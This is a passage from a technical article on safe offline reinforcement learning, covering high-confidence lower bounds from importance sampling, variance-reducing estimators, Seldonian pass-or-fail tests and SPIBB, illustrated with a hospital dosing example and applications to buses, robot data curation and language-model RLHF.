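L = average of Y − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

On the Mountain Car data, a threshold c of about 100 worked best, giving a last term of about 0.009 and a bound of 0.154. A higher c makes the last term larger, but a c that is too low discards real returns. The threshold can't depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose c on a twentieth of the trajectories and compute L on the rest. Another method compresses large weights logarithmically instead of cutting them off. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the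 resulting bounds also remain valid when the analyst uses them to choose among policies.

The truncated bound requires only that the weighted returns are independent and never negative. If rewards can be negative, the analyst must first shift and rescale the returns using a known minimum.

*Student's t-test* gets a tighter bound by assuming that the sample average follows a normal distribution. It subtracts t × s/√n from the sample average, where s is now the standard deviation of the X values and t is about 1.65 for a 95% bound in a large sample. By the central limit theorem, the assumption is nearly true when n is large, but it can take a great many trajectories to get there when a few enormous weights dominate the average.

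The *bootstrap* estimates the distribution of the average from the data. It draws n values from the sample with replacement, computes their average, and repeats this 2,000 times. A simple bootstrap bound is the 5th percentile of the 2,000 averages. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa ("bias corrected and accelerated"), which shifts that percentile to correct for bias and skew. It assumes that the sample is representative of the distribution it came from.

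### Testing the bounds on known data

Thomas and colleagues tested how often each method errs by drawing samples from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values and counted how often, over 100,000 trials, a bound exceeded 100.

| Method | Extra assumption | Error rate (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated concentration inequality | None | No errors in any trial |
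| Student's t-test | The sample average is normally distributed | Below 5% with few samples, approaching 5% with more |
| BCa bootstrap | The sample resembles the full distribution | About 5% at every sample size |

Thomas repeated the test in his dissertation with a million trials and samples as small as five, and found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%. The t-test is conservative here because when a sample average is too high, the cause is usually one large value. That value also increases the sample standard deviation s, and a larger s lowers the bound.

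The concentration inequality's perfect record is a sign that its bounds are lower than they need to be. By the formulas above, with 200 samples the t-test typically gives a bound of about 92, and the truncated inequality gives about 74. The inequality would err only if the sample average were more than five standard errors too high. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, a review by Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) of their work on recommendation systems at Adobe, calls this method "safe" but overly conservative. It calls the t-test and the bootstrap "semi-safe" because they rely on an assumption that is false but reasonable.

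How reasonable it is depends on the data, and the gamma test was fairly easy. Thomas and colleagues describe the gamma distribution's tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but the largest weighted return in the grid example was 76 times the mean. This gamma distribution has less than a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of producing a value 76 times its mean.

The test also has its long tail at the high end of the returns, where it is harmless. Hospitals worry most about rare disasters, which put the long tail at the low end. Suppose a policy scores 1 for 99% of patients and 0 for the 1% it injures, so its value is 0.99, and let every weight be 1 for simplicity. In 37% of samples of 100 patients, nobody is injured. All the returns are then 1, with no spread, so both the t-test and the bootstrap give a lower bound of 1, above the true value of 0.99. Their error rate is therefore 37% instead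 of 5%. For the same samples, the truncated inequality gives a lower bound of 0.91, which is correct because it is below 0.99.

A guarantee this cautious takes a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues built a simulator from the records of a large company's website, in which a policy chose between two classes of advertisement on each of up to 20 visits per user. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. Showing with 95% confidence that the new policy was better required 2 million trajectories with the truncated bound, which even then reached only 0.077. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. A busy website can collect 2 million trajectories in a week or so, but the hospital in the earlier example had forty thousand stays.

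### Why long trajectories cost so much data

The importance weight is a product, so its variation compounds with every decision. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy uses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The mean multiplier is 1, but the mean squared multiplier is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. After H steps the mean squared weight is 1.64ᴴ, which is about 141 for 10 steps and 19,800 for 20.

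The *effective sample size* is the number of recorded trajectories divided by the mean squared weight, counted here in trajectories collected under the new policy. For 10,000 recorded trajectories, the effective sample size is about 71 if each trajectory has 10 steps and about half of one trajectory if each has 20. To get the equivalent of 100 trajectories, the analyst would need about 2 million recorded trajectories at 20 steps and about 280 million at 30.

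Over 20 steps, the new policy would choose its preferred action at least 18 times in about two-thirds of its trajectories. The behaviour policy does so in about two of every 10,000, so in a dataset of that size, about two trajectories have to represent most of what the new policy would do. A typical trajectory in the data, with ten preferred actions and ten others, gets a weight of about 0.00004.

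In practice the analyst estimates the effective sample size from the weights in her data, as (Σw)²/Σw². For the 100 patients who got a single dose, it is 100²/325, or about 31. This estimate is never below 1, and it can be high merely because the sample is missing the trajectories with enormous weights. A high estimate therefore doesn't prove that coverage is good, though a low one is a reliable warning.

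*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the problem occurs even when the data are as varied as possible. If the behaviour policy picks between two actions uniformly at random and the new policy is deterministic, only about one trajectory in a million (2²⁰) matches the new policy for 20 steps. A moderately large dataset may contain plenty of information about every step, but importance sampling discards any trajectory with even one mismatch.

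Much less information is lost when the new policy stays close to the old one. If the new policy uses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of only 1.04 per step, and 10,000 trajectories of 20 steps are about as informative as 4,600 collected with the new policy.

### Estimators that vary less

The most common remedy is *weighted importance sampling*, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. Thomas found that its mean squared error was typically several orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary importance sampling. However, the estimate is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, so a small sample pulls the result towards the value of the behaviour policy. If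 the new policy is worse than the old one, the estimate therefore tends to be too high, which is the more dangerous error. The concentration inequality's guarantee also no longer applies, since it needs unbiased estimates from separate trajectories.

*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) shows the same tradeoff. Its estimator is often more accurate than the usual weighted one, but its bootstrapped intervals arguably lose some reliability because they surround a biased estimate.

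*Per-decision importance sampling* weights each reward by only the ratios up to that step, so the reward at step 5 needs only the first five. The estimate stays unbiased because an action can't affect a reward that came before it. In the two-action example, the mean squared weight on the step-5 reward is about 12 instead of 19,800. On the same 500,000 grid trajectories, Thomas's individual estimates ran from about 0.8 to 1.6, compared with 0 to 68 for ordinary importance sampling. The method requires a return that is a sum of rewards, and it has no advantage over ordinary importance sampling when the only reward comes at the end, as in the sepsis studies that score survival. A large weight on a negative reward also makes the estimate hugely negative, and the truncated bound needs values that are never negative. Thomas therefore subtracted the lowest possible reward from every reward before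 weighting and added the subtracted total back afterwards. On his test problems, this version typically had a mean squared error 1.5 to 15 times lower than ordinary importance sampling.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the weights with a prediction. The analyst first fits a function Q̂(s, a) that predicts the return from giving dose a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. Averaging Q̂ over the new policy's doses gives V̂(s), the predicted value of the state. She then corrects the prediction with what actually happened:

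estimate at step t = V̂(s) + [π(a | s)/β(a | s)] × (reward + γ × estimate at step t + 1 − Q̂(s, a))

In the earlier example of patients who got one dose, predicted returns of 0.5 for the low dose and 0.7 for the high dose give a V̂ of 0.66. A high-dose patient with a return of 0.8 contributes 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 under ordinary importance sampling but 0.66 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.06 under this method. A low-dose patient with a return of 0.5 contributes 0.125 under ordinary importance sampling and 0.66 under this method. The contributions lie much closer together because the large weights multiply only the prediction errors.

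The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the action probabilities or Q̂ is correct. Correct probabilities make the errors in Q̂ cancel out on average. If Q̂ is correct instead, the correction terms average zero, so wrong probabilities don't bias the estimate. When both are somewhat wrong, their errors multiply. The economics survey gives the condition under which a doubly robust estimator reaches the lowest variance possible without assuming a particular parametric model, which is that the product of the two errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01, so errors of about 0.1 in each would be borderline. The condition applies to large samples and doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular dataset. On long trajectories, the exploding weights also multiply the large errors left by a poor Q̂.

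*Marginalised* estimators avoid the long product. They weight each recorded step by a single ratio, which is how much more often the new policy would reach that state and dose than the behaviour policy did. In the two-action example, if the actions don't influence the next state, the ratio at step 20 is 1.8 or 0.2, just as at step 1. Ten thousand trajectories then give an effective sample size of about 6,100 for estimating the reward at step 20. According to the survey, the attainable variance is polynomial in the length of the trajectory instead of exponential. But the ratios have to be estimated, and the method is valid only if the recorded state includes everything that matters for the future. Many sepsis datasets record four-hour averages, which is a good reason to doubt that their states include everything that matters.

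An analyst can also learn a model of how patients respond and run the new policy in it, without using weights. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) resamples the trajectories, refits the model each time and takes a low percentile of the predicted values as an approximate lower bound. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a related method on problems with few enough states to list in a table. Its intervals were substantially shorter than those from alternative methods when the data came from a policy other than the one being evaluated, and they contained the true value acceptably often, especially with small and moderate samples.

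In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches on Mountain Car. Their data came from a half-trained agent that acted at random 30% of the time. In each of ten rounds, they received 300 new trajectories, trained a policy on 20 of them and used the rest to compute a bootstrapped 95% lower bound on its value. Two of the three learning methods produced policies that beat the half-trained agent. Weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, but a learned model and a doubly robust estimator both did, by the fourth round for one of the learning methods.

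Radi and colleagues conclude that it is better to use estimators less sensitive to the distance between the two policies. That is good advice if the model is accurate, as it can be for a car in a valley. But the bootstrap only measures how much a model's predictions vary from sample to sample, so if every refitted model makes the same mistake, the interval is narrow and wrong. The misleading forecasts in Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulations also came from learned predictions. *PERRY* (2025) presents two methods for computing confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together.

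### Newer bounds and repeated looks

Much recent work gets tighter bounds from a betting argument. To test whether the true mean could be as low as m, the analyst imagines a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the mean is higher. Each trajectory multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(X − m), where the gambler picks λ between 0 and 1/m before seeing X. If the true mean is m or lower, the game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So if it reaches 20, the analyst can reject m with 95% confidence. The lower bound is the highest m that the analyst can reject.

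For example, with m = 0.5 and λ = 1, nine weighted returns of 0.9 in a row multiply the money by 1.4⁹ = 20.7, which is enough. The method suits importance sampling because a very large X only increases the winnings, and the calculation needs no upper limit on the weights.

*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) uses betting to get a lower bound on a policy's value in *contextual bandits*, problems with a single decision per case, such as choosing one advertisement for one visit. Applying the same method to 1 minus the reward gives an upper bound, and the paper's theorem limits both the width of the resulting interval and its error rate. *STaR-Bets* (2025) concerns averages in general, not old data in particular. It argues that earlier betting strategies had the wrong objective for a sample of fixed size, and designs a new strategy to give tighter intervals.

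The gambler's chance of *ever* reaching 1/δ is at most δ, so the analyst can check the result as often as she likes. But *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing programs, stresses that the guarantee for an ordinary fixed-sample interval doesn't cover checking it repeatedly and using the data to decide when to stop. If the analyst keeps recomputing a t-test bound after every patient indefinitely, it will eventually rise above the true value.

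A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) developed such sequences for policy values without assuming any relationship between situations, actions and rewards. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) builds on them to search for the best policy in a set. For monthly checks of one fixed policy at δ = 0.01, a confidence sequence keeps the chance of any false bound at or below 1%, while separate intervals could let it rise to as much as 12% over a year. But the confidence sequence's bound on any particular date is usually looser, and a sequence for one policy doesn't cover a new policy trained each month.

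Confidence sequences don't remove the basic problem with importance sampling. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* notes that large weights are still a problem when the data rarely contain what the new policy would choose. In principle, a betting bound can treat a whole hospital stay as one observation with one weight, but that weight is still the same product over 30 doses.

If the hospital can influence how it collects data, it may gain more from that than from a better formula. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a platform with 10,000 items to recommend and a new policy that would choose among the 10 best. They compared data from uniformly random recommendations with data from a policy that chose among the 10 items with the highest estimated rewards. A thousand records from the targeted policy gave the same accuracy as 100,000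 random ones, because a random recommendation has only a one in a thousand chance of being an item the new policy might choose, and 37% of random datasets with 1,000 records contain no such item. The paper also shows that uniform randomisation protects best against the worst case when nobody knows the new policy or the rewards in advance. A hospital could apply the idea only within the range of doses that its clinicians already consider acceptable.

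### What a 95% bound guarantees

Thomas describes a misunderstanding he encountered when presenting this work. An executive asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's value, and the researcher computes 0.8. It would be wrong to report that the policy's value is at least 0.8 with probability 95%, because the value is a fixed number and so is the bound once computed. The claim that the value is at least 0.8 is therefore either true or false.

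Like the error rate δ, the 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated datasets. If 100 hospitals with the same kind of patients and the same behaviour policy each computed a bound for the same new policy from their own records, on average at least 95 of the bounds would be at or below that policy's true value.

A procedure can ignore the data and still give a valid 95% lower bound. For any policy whose value lies between 0 and 1, it could report a bound of 0 with probability 95% and a bound of 1 with probability 5%. But a hospital that received the 1 would have no reason to trust it. To estimate the probability that this policy is good given these records, the hospital would also need a judgment of how probable that was before it saw them.

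The guarantee also covers only the average return, not the outcome for each patient. Suppose every patient currently has an expected return of 0.80. A new policy raises it to 0.85 for 90% of patients and lowers it to 0.50 for the 10% with failing kidneys. The average rises to 0.815, so even unlimited perfect data would show that the new policy is better on average. The hospital can compute a separate bound for the kidney patients, but with a tenth of the records, the part of the margin due to random variation is about three times as wide.

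Some researchers have therefore bounded other features of the outcome. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes that earlier guarantees covered the expected return, and instead bounds the variance, which measures how widely outcomes would vary. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) deals with quantiles, such as the return that all but the worst 5% of patients would exceed. Rare failures determine such a quantile, and the paper's main result is that a policy becomes harder to certify when the analysis keeps only the distribution of outcomes and discards which action came before each failure. In the paper's simplest model, keeping a count of the actions removes this added difficulty. In its experiments, recovering the lost information could change the decision whether to deploy a policy.

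## Theory: releasing a policy only if it passes a statistical test

A lower bound on a policy's value holds at its stated confidence only if the analyst chose the policy without looking at the records used to compute the bound. But the hospital's analyst wants to search thousands of dosing rules for a good one, and those records are her only data. In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues dealt with this by using one part of the records to search for a policy and the rest to give it a single pass-or-fail test.

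### One candidate and one test

The hospital supplies its records, a performance floor and a tolerated error rate δ. The floor might be the present rule's average return, say 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ might be 0.05. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It puts a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set. Forty thousand stays would give 8,000 for training and 32,000 for testing.
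2. It searches for a good policy using only the training set, and settles on one *candidate*.
3. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test set, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound reaches the floor, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the hospital keeps its present rule.

A bad policy passes the test only if its true value is below 0.50 and its bound is 0.50 or higher. The bound would then be above the true value, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid. This argument does not depend on how the search works, so the analyst can use any method for step 2, including Q-learning. If a poor search produces a candidate that favours doses nurses never gave, few recorded trajectories will match it, so its bound will be low and it will probably fail the test.

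For each policy it considers, the search that Thomas and colleagues propose uses the training set to predict the bound that the test set would give. Suppose policy A has an estimated value of 0.62 and a predicted bound of 0.47, while policy B has an estimated value of 0.56 and a predicted bound of 0.52. The search picks B, because A's bound would probably be too low to pass the test. If no policy seems likely to pass, the search picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

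With few trajectories, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails. A second version therefore considers only blends of the present rule and a new one. In an equal blend, a dose that the present rule gives 40% of the time would be given between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly hiding part of the training set and checking its predictions on that part.

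### What goes wrong with more than one test

Suppose the analyst skipped the split and tested 20 candidates on all the data, and that all 20 are unsafe. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes and she releases an unsafe policy is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is the *multiple-comparisons problem*. Tests that share data are not really independent, but the error rate can still be as high as the number of candidates times δ. Thomas and colleagues give the example of two policies, for which it can reach 2δ. For thousands of policies with δ at 5%, this limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

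The split avoids this because the algorithm chooses the candidate before it uses the test set, but the split works for only one test. If the hospital got "no solution found" and kept testing new candidates on the same 32,000 stays until one passed, the problem would return in full.

Data splitting means that neither the search nor the test gets all the data. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters on a problem from a large consumer technology company. There were 2,949 candidate policies for deciding which users should get text messages, and about 13,000 records from a randomised trial. A policy had to keep more users without raising delivery costs by more than 50%. The effects were tiny compared with the noise, and data splitting often picked a policy that looked fine in one part of the data but failed in the other.

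One alternative is to test every policy on all the data and divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). With a 10% error rate and two requirements for each of 2,949 policies, each test may err only 0.0017% of the time, so the bounds become very loose. Cho and colleagues' own method adds random noise when it chooses a shortlist, so that no single record has much influence on which policies are included. It then tests the shortlist on all the data again, with slightly stricter bounds to account for the remaining influence. It found a policy that passed up to 300% more often than the other methods did, and none of the methods exceeded the permitted error rate. But it covers only problems with a single decision per person and a fixed list of policies, and it needs known action probabilities, so the hospital could not use it as it stands.

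Splitting the data also adds luck, because the result depends on which trajectories land in which part. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) recommends splitting many times and passing only if at least half of the splits pass. In the worst case this doubles the error rate. If each split wrongly passes with probability δ, the share of splits that wrongly pass averages δ, and that share can reach one half in at most a fraction 2δ of datasets. Each split may also produce a different candidate, so a majority of passes would suggest that the hospital's present rule can be improved, but not which new rule to adopt.

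### Data needed and errors observed

Thomas and colleagues compared the safe version of their algorithm, which uses the truncated concentration inequality, with the "semi-safe" versions, which use the t-test or the bootstrap. On Mountain Car, they ran 100 trials with each of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories. The safe version never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but it improved the policy with 900, or with 400 when it used blended policies. The t-test version needed less data, and the bootstrap version needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three found an optimal policy.

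They also built Daedalus, a version for repeated use that runs each policy that passes, collects new trajectories and tries again. The limit δ applies to each round separately, so the risk adds up over the rounds. Daedalus discards its test set after each successful change, which keeps the test data independent of the choice of candidate but wastes data. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the old test records, which can introduce a bias. The result of the first test determines which policy collects the next trajectories, and those trajectories help to choose the second candidate, so the old records can influence the choice of a candidate that is then tested partly on them. Thomas and colleagues expected this bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set, and they used Daedalus2 in all three case studies, with δ = 0.05 and the initial policy's estimated value as the floor.

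| Problem | Runs averaged | Policies wrongly declared safe (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a 4 × 4 grid, starting from a decent handmade policy | 100 | None |
| Mountain Car | 100 | Under 0.6% with every version |
| Choosing advertisements, with data from a Fortune 20 company | 10 | None |

The methods ranked in the same order as before. The concentration inequality needed the most data, and the bootstrap found guaranteed improvements with as few as 50 trajectories.

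These error rates are reassuring, but they are a weak test of the guarantee. The algorithm can wrongly pass a policy only if the search produces a bad one, which probably seldom happened on these problems. The advertising result also comes from only ten runs, and ten runs without an error would be unsurprising even if the true chance of an error were 20% per run. Because Daedalus2 does not strictly meet the proof's assumptions, its low error rates are evidence that the method works in practice but do not confirm the theorem.

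### Letting the user say what counts as harm

The 2015 algorithm guards against only one kind of failure, a low average return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2019, extended the idea to any harm that the user can measure. Their condition is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm and a(D) is its output. The function g measures the unwanted behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The user chooses g and δ, and may set several such conditions at once. Setting g to the floor minus the policy's value reproduces the 2015 guarantee.

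The paper calls algorithms that meet the condition *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Thomas explains in the UMass Amherst press release *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* that Asimov's robots had to be certain of never harming anyone, which left them unable to act, and that Seldon used probabilities instead. An algorithm is "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average is normally distributed. The algorithms in the paper split the data, choose one candidate and test it, much as before.

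The first experiment has no sequence of decisions. The researchers took records of 43,303 students in Brazil and predicted their average grades over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. They defined unfairness as a difference in average prediction error:

| average of (predicted − actual) for men − average of (predicted − actual) for women | ≤ 0.05

Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's web page about the research. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the gap within 0.05 points with roughly 95% confidence, and neither returned "no solution found".

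The researchers then predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under each of five common definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian methods reliably enforced all five over 250 trials, and they lost little accuracy. Two existing methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition.

The experiment closest to the hospital's problem concerned a *bolus calculator*, which sets the insulin dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. It used a simulator of human metabolism, in which each trajectory was one day. The Seldonian algorithm could change the calculator only if it was confident that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials it never made a change that made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The comparison algorithm used the same kind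 of importance-weighted estimates and a reward that penalised low blood sugar, but it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The penalty affected which policy scored best on the data, but it did not test whether that score was reliable.

This shows that the test adds something a penalty lacks, but not that it beats every alternative. The comparison algorithm took the policy with the highest estimate, and a batch method that discounts poorly supported estimates might have done better. The simulation also used the quasi-Seldonian version, so the good results don't follow from an exact guarantee.

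### Whether the burden moves to the designer

Thomas and colleagues say that their framework shifts the burden of ensuring good behaviour from an algorithm's user to its designer. This is true of one difficult job, setting the penalty for bad outcomes. Usually, a doctor who wants to prevent low blood sugar has to decide how large that penalty should be. If it is too small, the algorithm picks a policy that causes more lows in exchange for better readings on other days, and if it is too large, the policy lets blood sugar run high. To choose well, she would have to know how the possible policies affect both lows and highs, which is what she hoped to learn from the data. With the Seldonian algorithm, she marks the days that had dangerous lows and requires that a new policy not make them more frequent. The designer has to supply a bound that works for whatever she marks.

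UMass Amherst's page argues that this is where the responsibility belongs, because people who use learning algorithms are often experts in their own field and not in statistics. That is reasonable, but the user still has to decide what counts as harm and how often the algorithm may fail, and to vouch for the records. If the algorithm returns "no solution found", she also has to work out whether she had too little data or asked for something impossible, such as meeting several common definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once.

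The evidence for the shift is also incomplete. Researchers wrote the constraints used in the experiments, so the results show that the algorithms can enforce a constraint, but not whether a doctor or an admissions officer would write a good one.

### Wrong definitions, bad records and empty answers

The guarantee covers only the quantities that the user constrains. If the hospital limits only how often blood sugar is low, a policy can pass the test and still leave more patients with dangerously high readings. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not address harms the user never considered. They reply, in part, that the user only has to recognise harm when she sees it, and can add further constraints, such as a limit on the time patients spend with high blood sugar. An explicit constraint is arguably also easier for a committee to read and dispute than a penalty inside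 a reward function. But each constraint adds its own chance of error, so with five constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the chance of releasing a policy that breaks at least one could be as high as 25%.

Bad records are harder to handle, because the test cannot detect them. If the same mistake runs through all the hospital's files, as with drugs paired with their own results, the training and test sets both contain it. A few bad records can also be enough to change the result. For example, suppose a policy's weighted returns average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 1, in a test set of 10,000 stays. With the truncated bound from the previous section and a threshold of 20, the 95% lower bound is 0.36, and the policy fails against a floor of 0.50. If a database fault then replaces 1% of the stays with false ones whose weighted returns are each 20, the average rises to 0.60 and the bound to 0.52,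 so the policy passes.

A lower threshold would limit the damage from the false stays. With a threshold of 5, they could raise the average to at most about 0.45, and the policy would still fail the test. But a lower threshold also cuts off genuine returns, which makes good policies harder to approve. The hospital could also check the records with the largest weights by hand, since a few stays often decide the result. Neither measure helps against a mistake that affects every record.

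The last difficulty is that a method can be safe by never doing anything. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the framework, acknowledges that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" is formally Seldonian. It says the designer's objective should give such an algorithm a low score, so that designers look for ones that refuse less often. It adds that the user can fall back on an existing solution, but that the framework may not suit applications where some other decision has to be made. A new ward with no dosing rule would be one example.

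How often the hospital would get a refusal depends mostly on how large an improvement is available. With the t-test, a policy needs roughly

n = (1.65 + 0.84)² × s² / gain²

test trajectories for an 80% chance of passing at δ = 0.05, where s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns. If s is 2 and the new policy is better by 0.05, n is about 9,900. The hospital's 32,000 test stays would be plenty. If the gain is 0.01, n is about 248,000 and the likely answer is "no solution found", even though the policy is better. A refusal therefore means that these data could not show an improvement with this candidate. It does not mean that the present rule is the best available, or that keeping it is harmless. If the better rule would prevent injuries, patients pay for every year in which the hospital lacks the data to approve it.

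### Buses, training data and language models

Several recent methods build on the test, and they differ in how much of its guarantee they keep.

Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply this approach in *Hi-CoLA* to buses that can leave their route to pick up passengers on request. Computing a lower bound for every policy in a search is slow, so they compute it for many small variations of the current policy and train a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. The search then changes the parameters in the direction that raises the predicted bound, and stops when the policy differs too much from the one that produced the data.

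In a simulation with nine stops, Hi-CoLA raised average hourly ridership in the worst 5% of cases by 11.3%, from 57.1 passengers to 63.5. Daedalus raised it by 0.8%, and conservative Q-learning, the best of the ordinary batch methods compared, raised it by 8.6%. When the initial policy made detours at random, Hi-CoLA still reached 63.4 passengers. A policy trained for a real Chicago bus route in a traffic simulator also improved steadily.

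These are good results for a learning method, but the claim of guaranteed performance is doubtful because the paper describes no test on records that the search had not used. The network learns from bounds computed on one dataset, and the search then looks for the policy with the highest predicted bound. The search will therefore favour policies that did well in that dataset by chance or whose bounds the network overestimates, which is the multiple-comparisons problem again. A transit operator could fix this by collecting new trips under the old policy and testing the final candidate on them once.

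*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) tests the training data instead of the policy. Its method is for cases where nobody can write down a cost for every action, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer. A network learns from these comparisons to score whole trajectories, and the method keeps the trajectories that score above a threshold. Someone also labels 200 trajectories by whether their total cost went over budget. The method uses these labels to certify, with δ = 0.1, that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe. It then trains a policy to imitate the selected trajectories.

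The method tests several thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from the strictest down, and stops at the first failure. This avoids the multiple-comparisons problem without dividing δ among the tests, because a false certificate requires the first truly bad threshold in the sequence to pass, which happens with probability at most δ. At the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of trajectories, about 30 of the 200 answers are relevant, and the selection passes if no more than about 4 of those are unsafe.

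The method issued a certificate on four of fifteen simulated robot tasks, and its policies stayed within the cost budget on twelve. Haroon and Fleming repeated the certification with 2,000 fresh samples of answers for each task and setting, and the rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%. They also show that refusals are predictable. If even the best selection contains more than 25% unsafe trajectories, extra answers won't lead to a certificate.

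In one of Haroon and Fleming's experiments, δ differed from the chance that a released result is bad. On a task with a four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate in under 1% of samples, and every one of those certificates was false. The guarantee still held because certificates were so rare. Haroon and Fleming therefore also report an estimate of how often the method would issue a certificate, and δ divided by that estimate.

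A training set of mostly safe trajectories does not guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The hospital can use a certificate for the data to judge whether the examples are good enough to learn from, but it would still have to test the dosing rule learned from them.

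Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the test to language models. Developers commonly train these models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Chittepu and colleagues train one network to predict which answer people find more helpful, and another, the cost model, to predict which they find more harmful. They then train the language model to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit. After training, the language model answers prompts held back for the test, and the cost model scores the answers. The method returns the language model only if the upper bound on its average cost, calculated with a t-test, is at or below the limit.

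This setting avoids the worst statistical difficulty of the hospital's problem. The test needs no importance weights because the language model can write new answers to old prompts, whereas the hospital can't give its past patients new doses.

In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether it would reject an unsafe one. Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one, Safe RLHF, at five cost limits, with only one trial at each. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts and rated their model's answers less harmful in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied.

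The weak point is the cost model, which defines harm for both the training and the test. It learns only from comparisons, and the predicted probability that people find one answer more harmful than another depends on the difference between their costs:

P(first answer is more harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost of first − cost of second))

Adding 3 to every cost changes none of these probabilities, but it could turn a pass into a failure. The comparisons therefore do not determine what a cost of zero means, although the main test uses zero as its limit. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. The test also limits only the average cost, so a model can pass even if some of its answers are very harmful.

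The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if harmful requests become more common, or if people reword them to get around the model's training. Users of a public system have a reason to do this, so the assumption is riskier there than for a hospital dosing rule, which patients are not trying to defeat.

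## Theory: changing the current policy only where the data allow it

The pass/fail test gives one verdict on a whole policy. A new dosing rule may have plenty of evidence behind it for most patients and almost none for those with failing kidneys, but the hospital has to take all of it or none. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, decide separately for each action in each state. Their algorithm, SPIBB, can change the baseline where there are enough records and has to copy it everywhere else. (This "bootstrapping" has nothing to do with the bootstrap bounds described earlier.)

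### Counting the records behind each action

In its basic form, SPIBB works on problems with few enough states to list. It needs the data, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N:

1. It counts how often each action appears in each state.
2. It builds a model of the environment from the average reward after each action and the frequency of each next state.
3. Wherever an action has fewer than N records, it fixes that action's probability at the baseline's.
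4. In each state, it gives all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated return. It then recalculates the returns under the new policy and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the hospital's records for one state contain 200 low doses, 40 medium ones and 3 high ones, and that N is 10.

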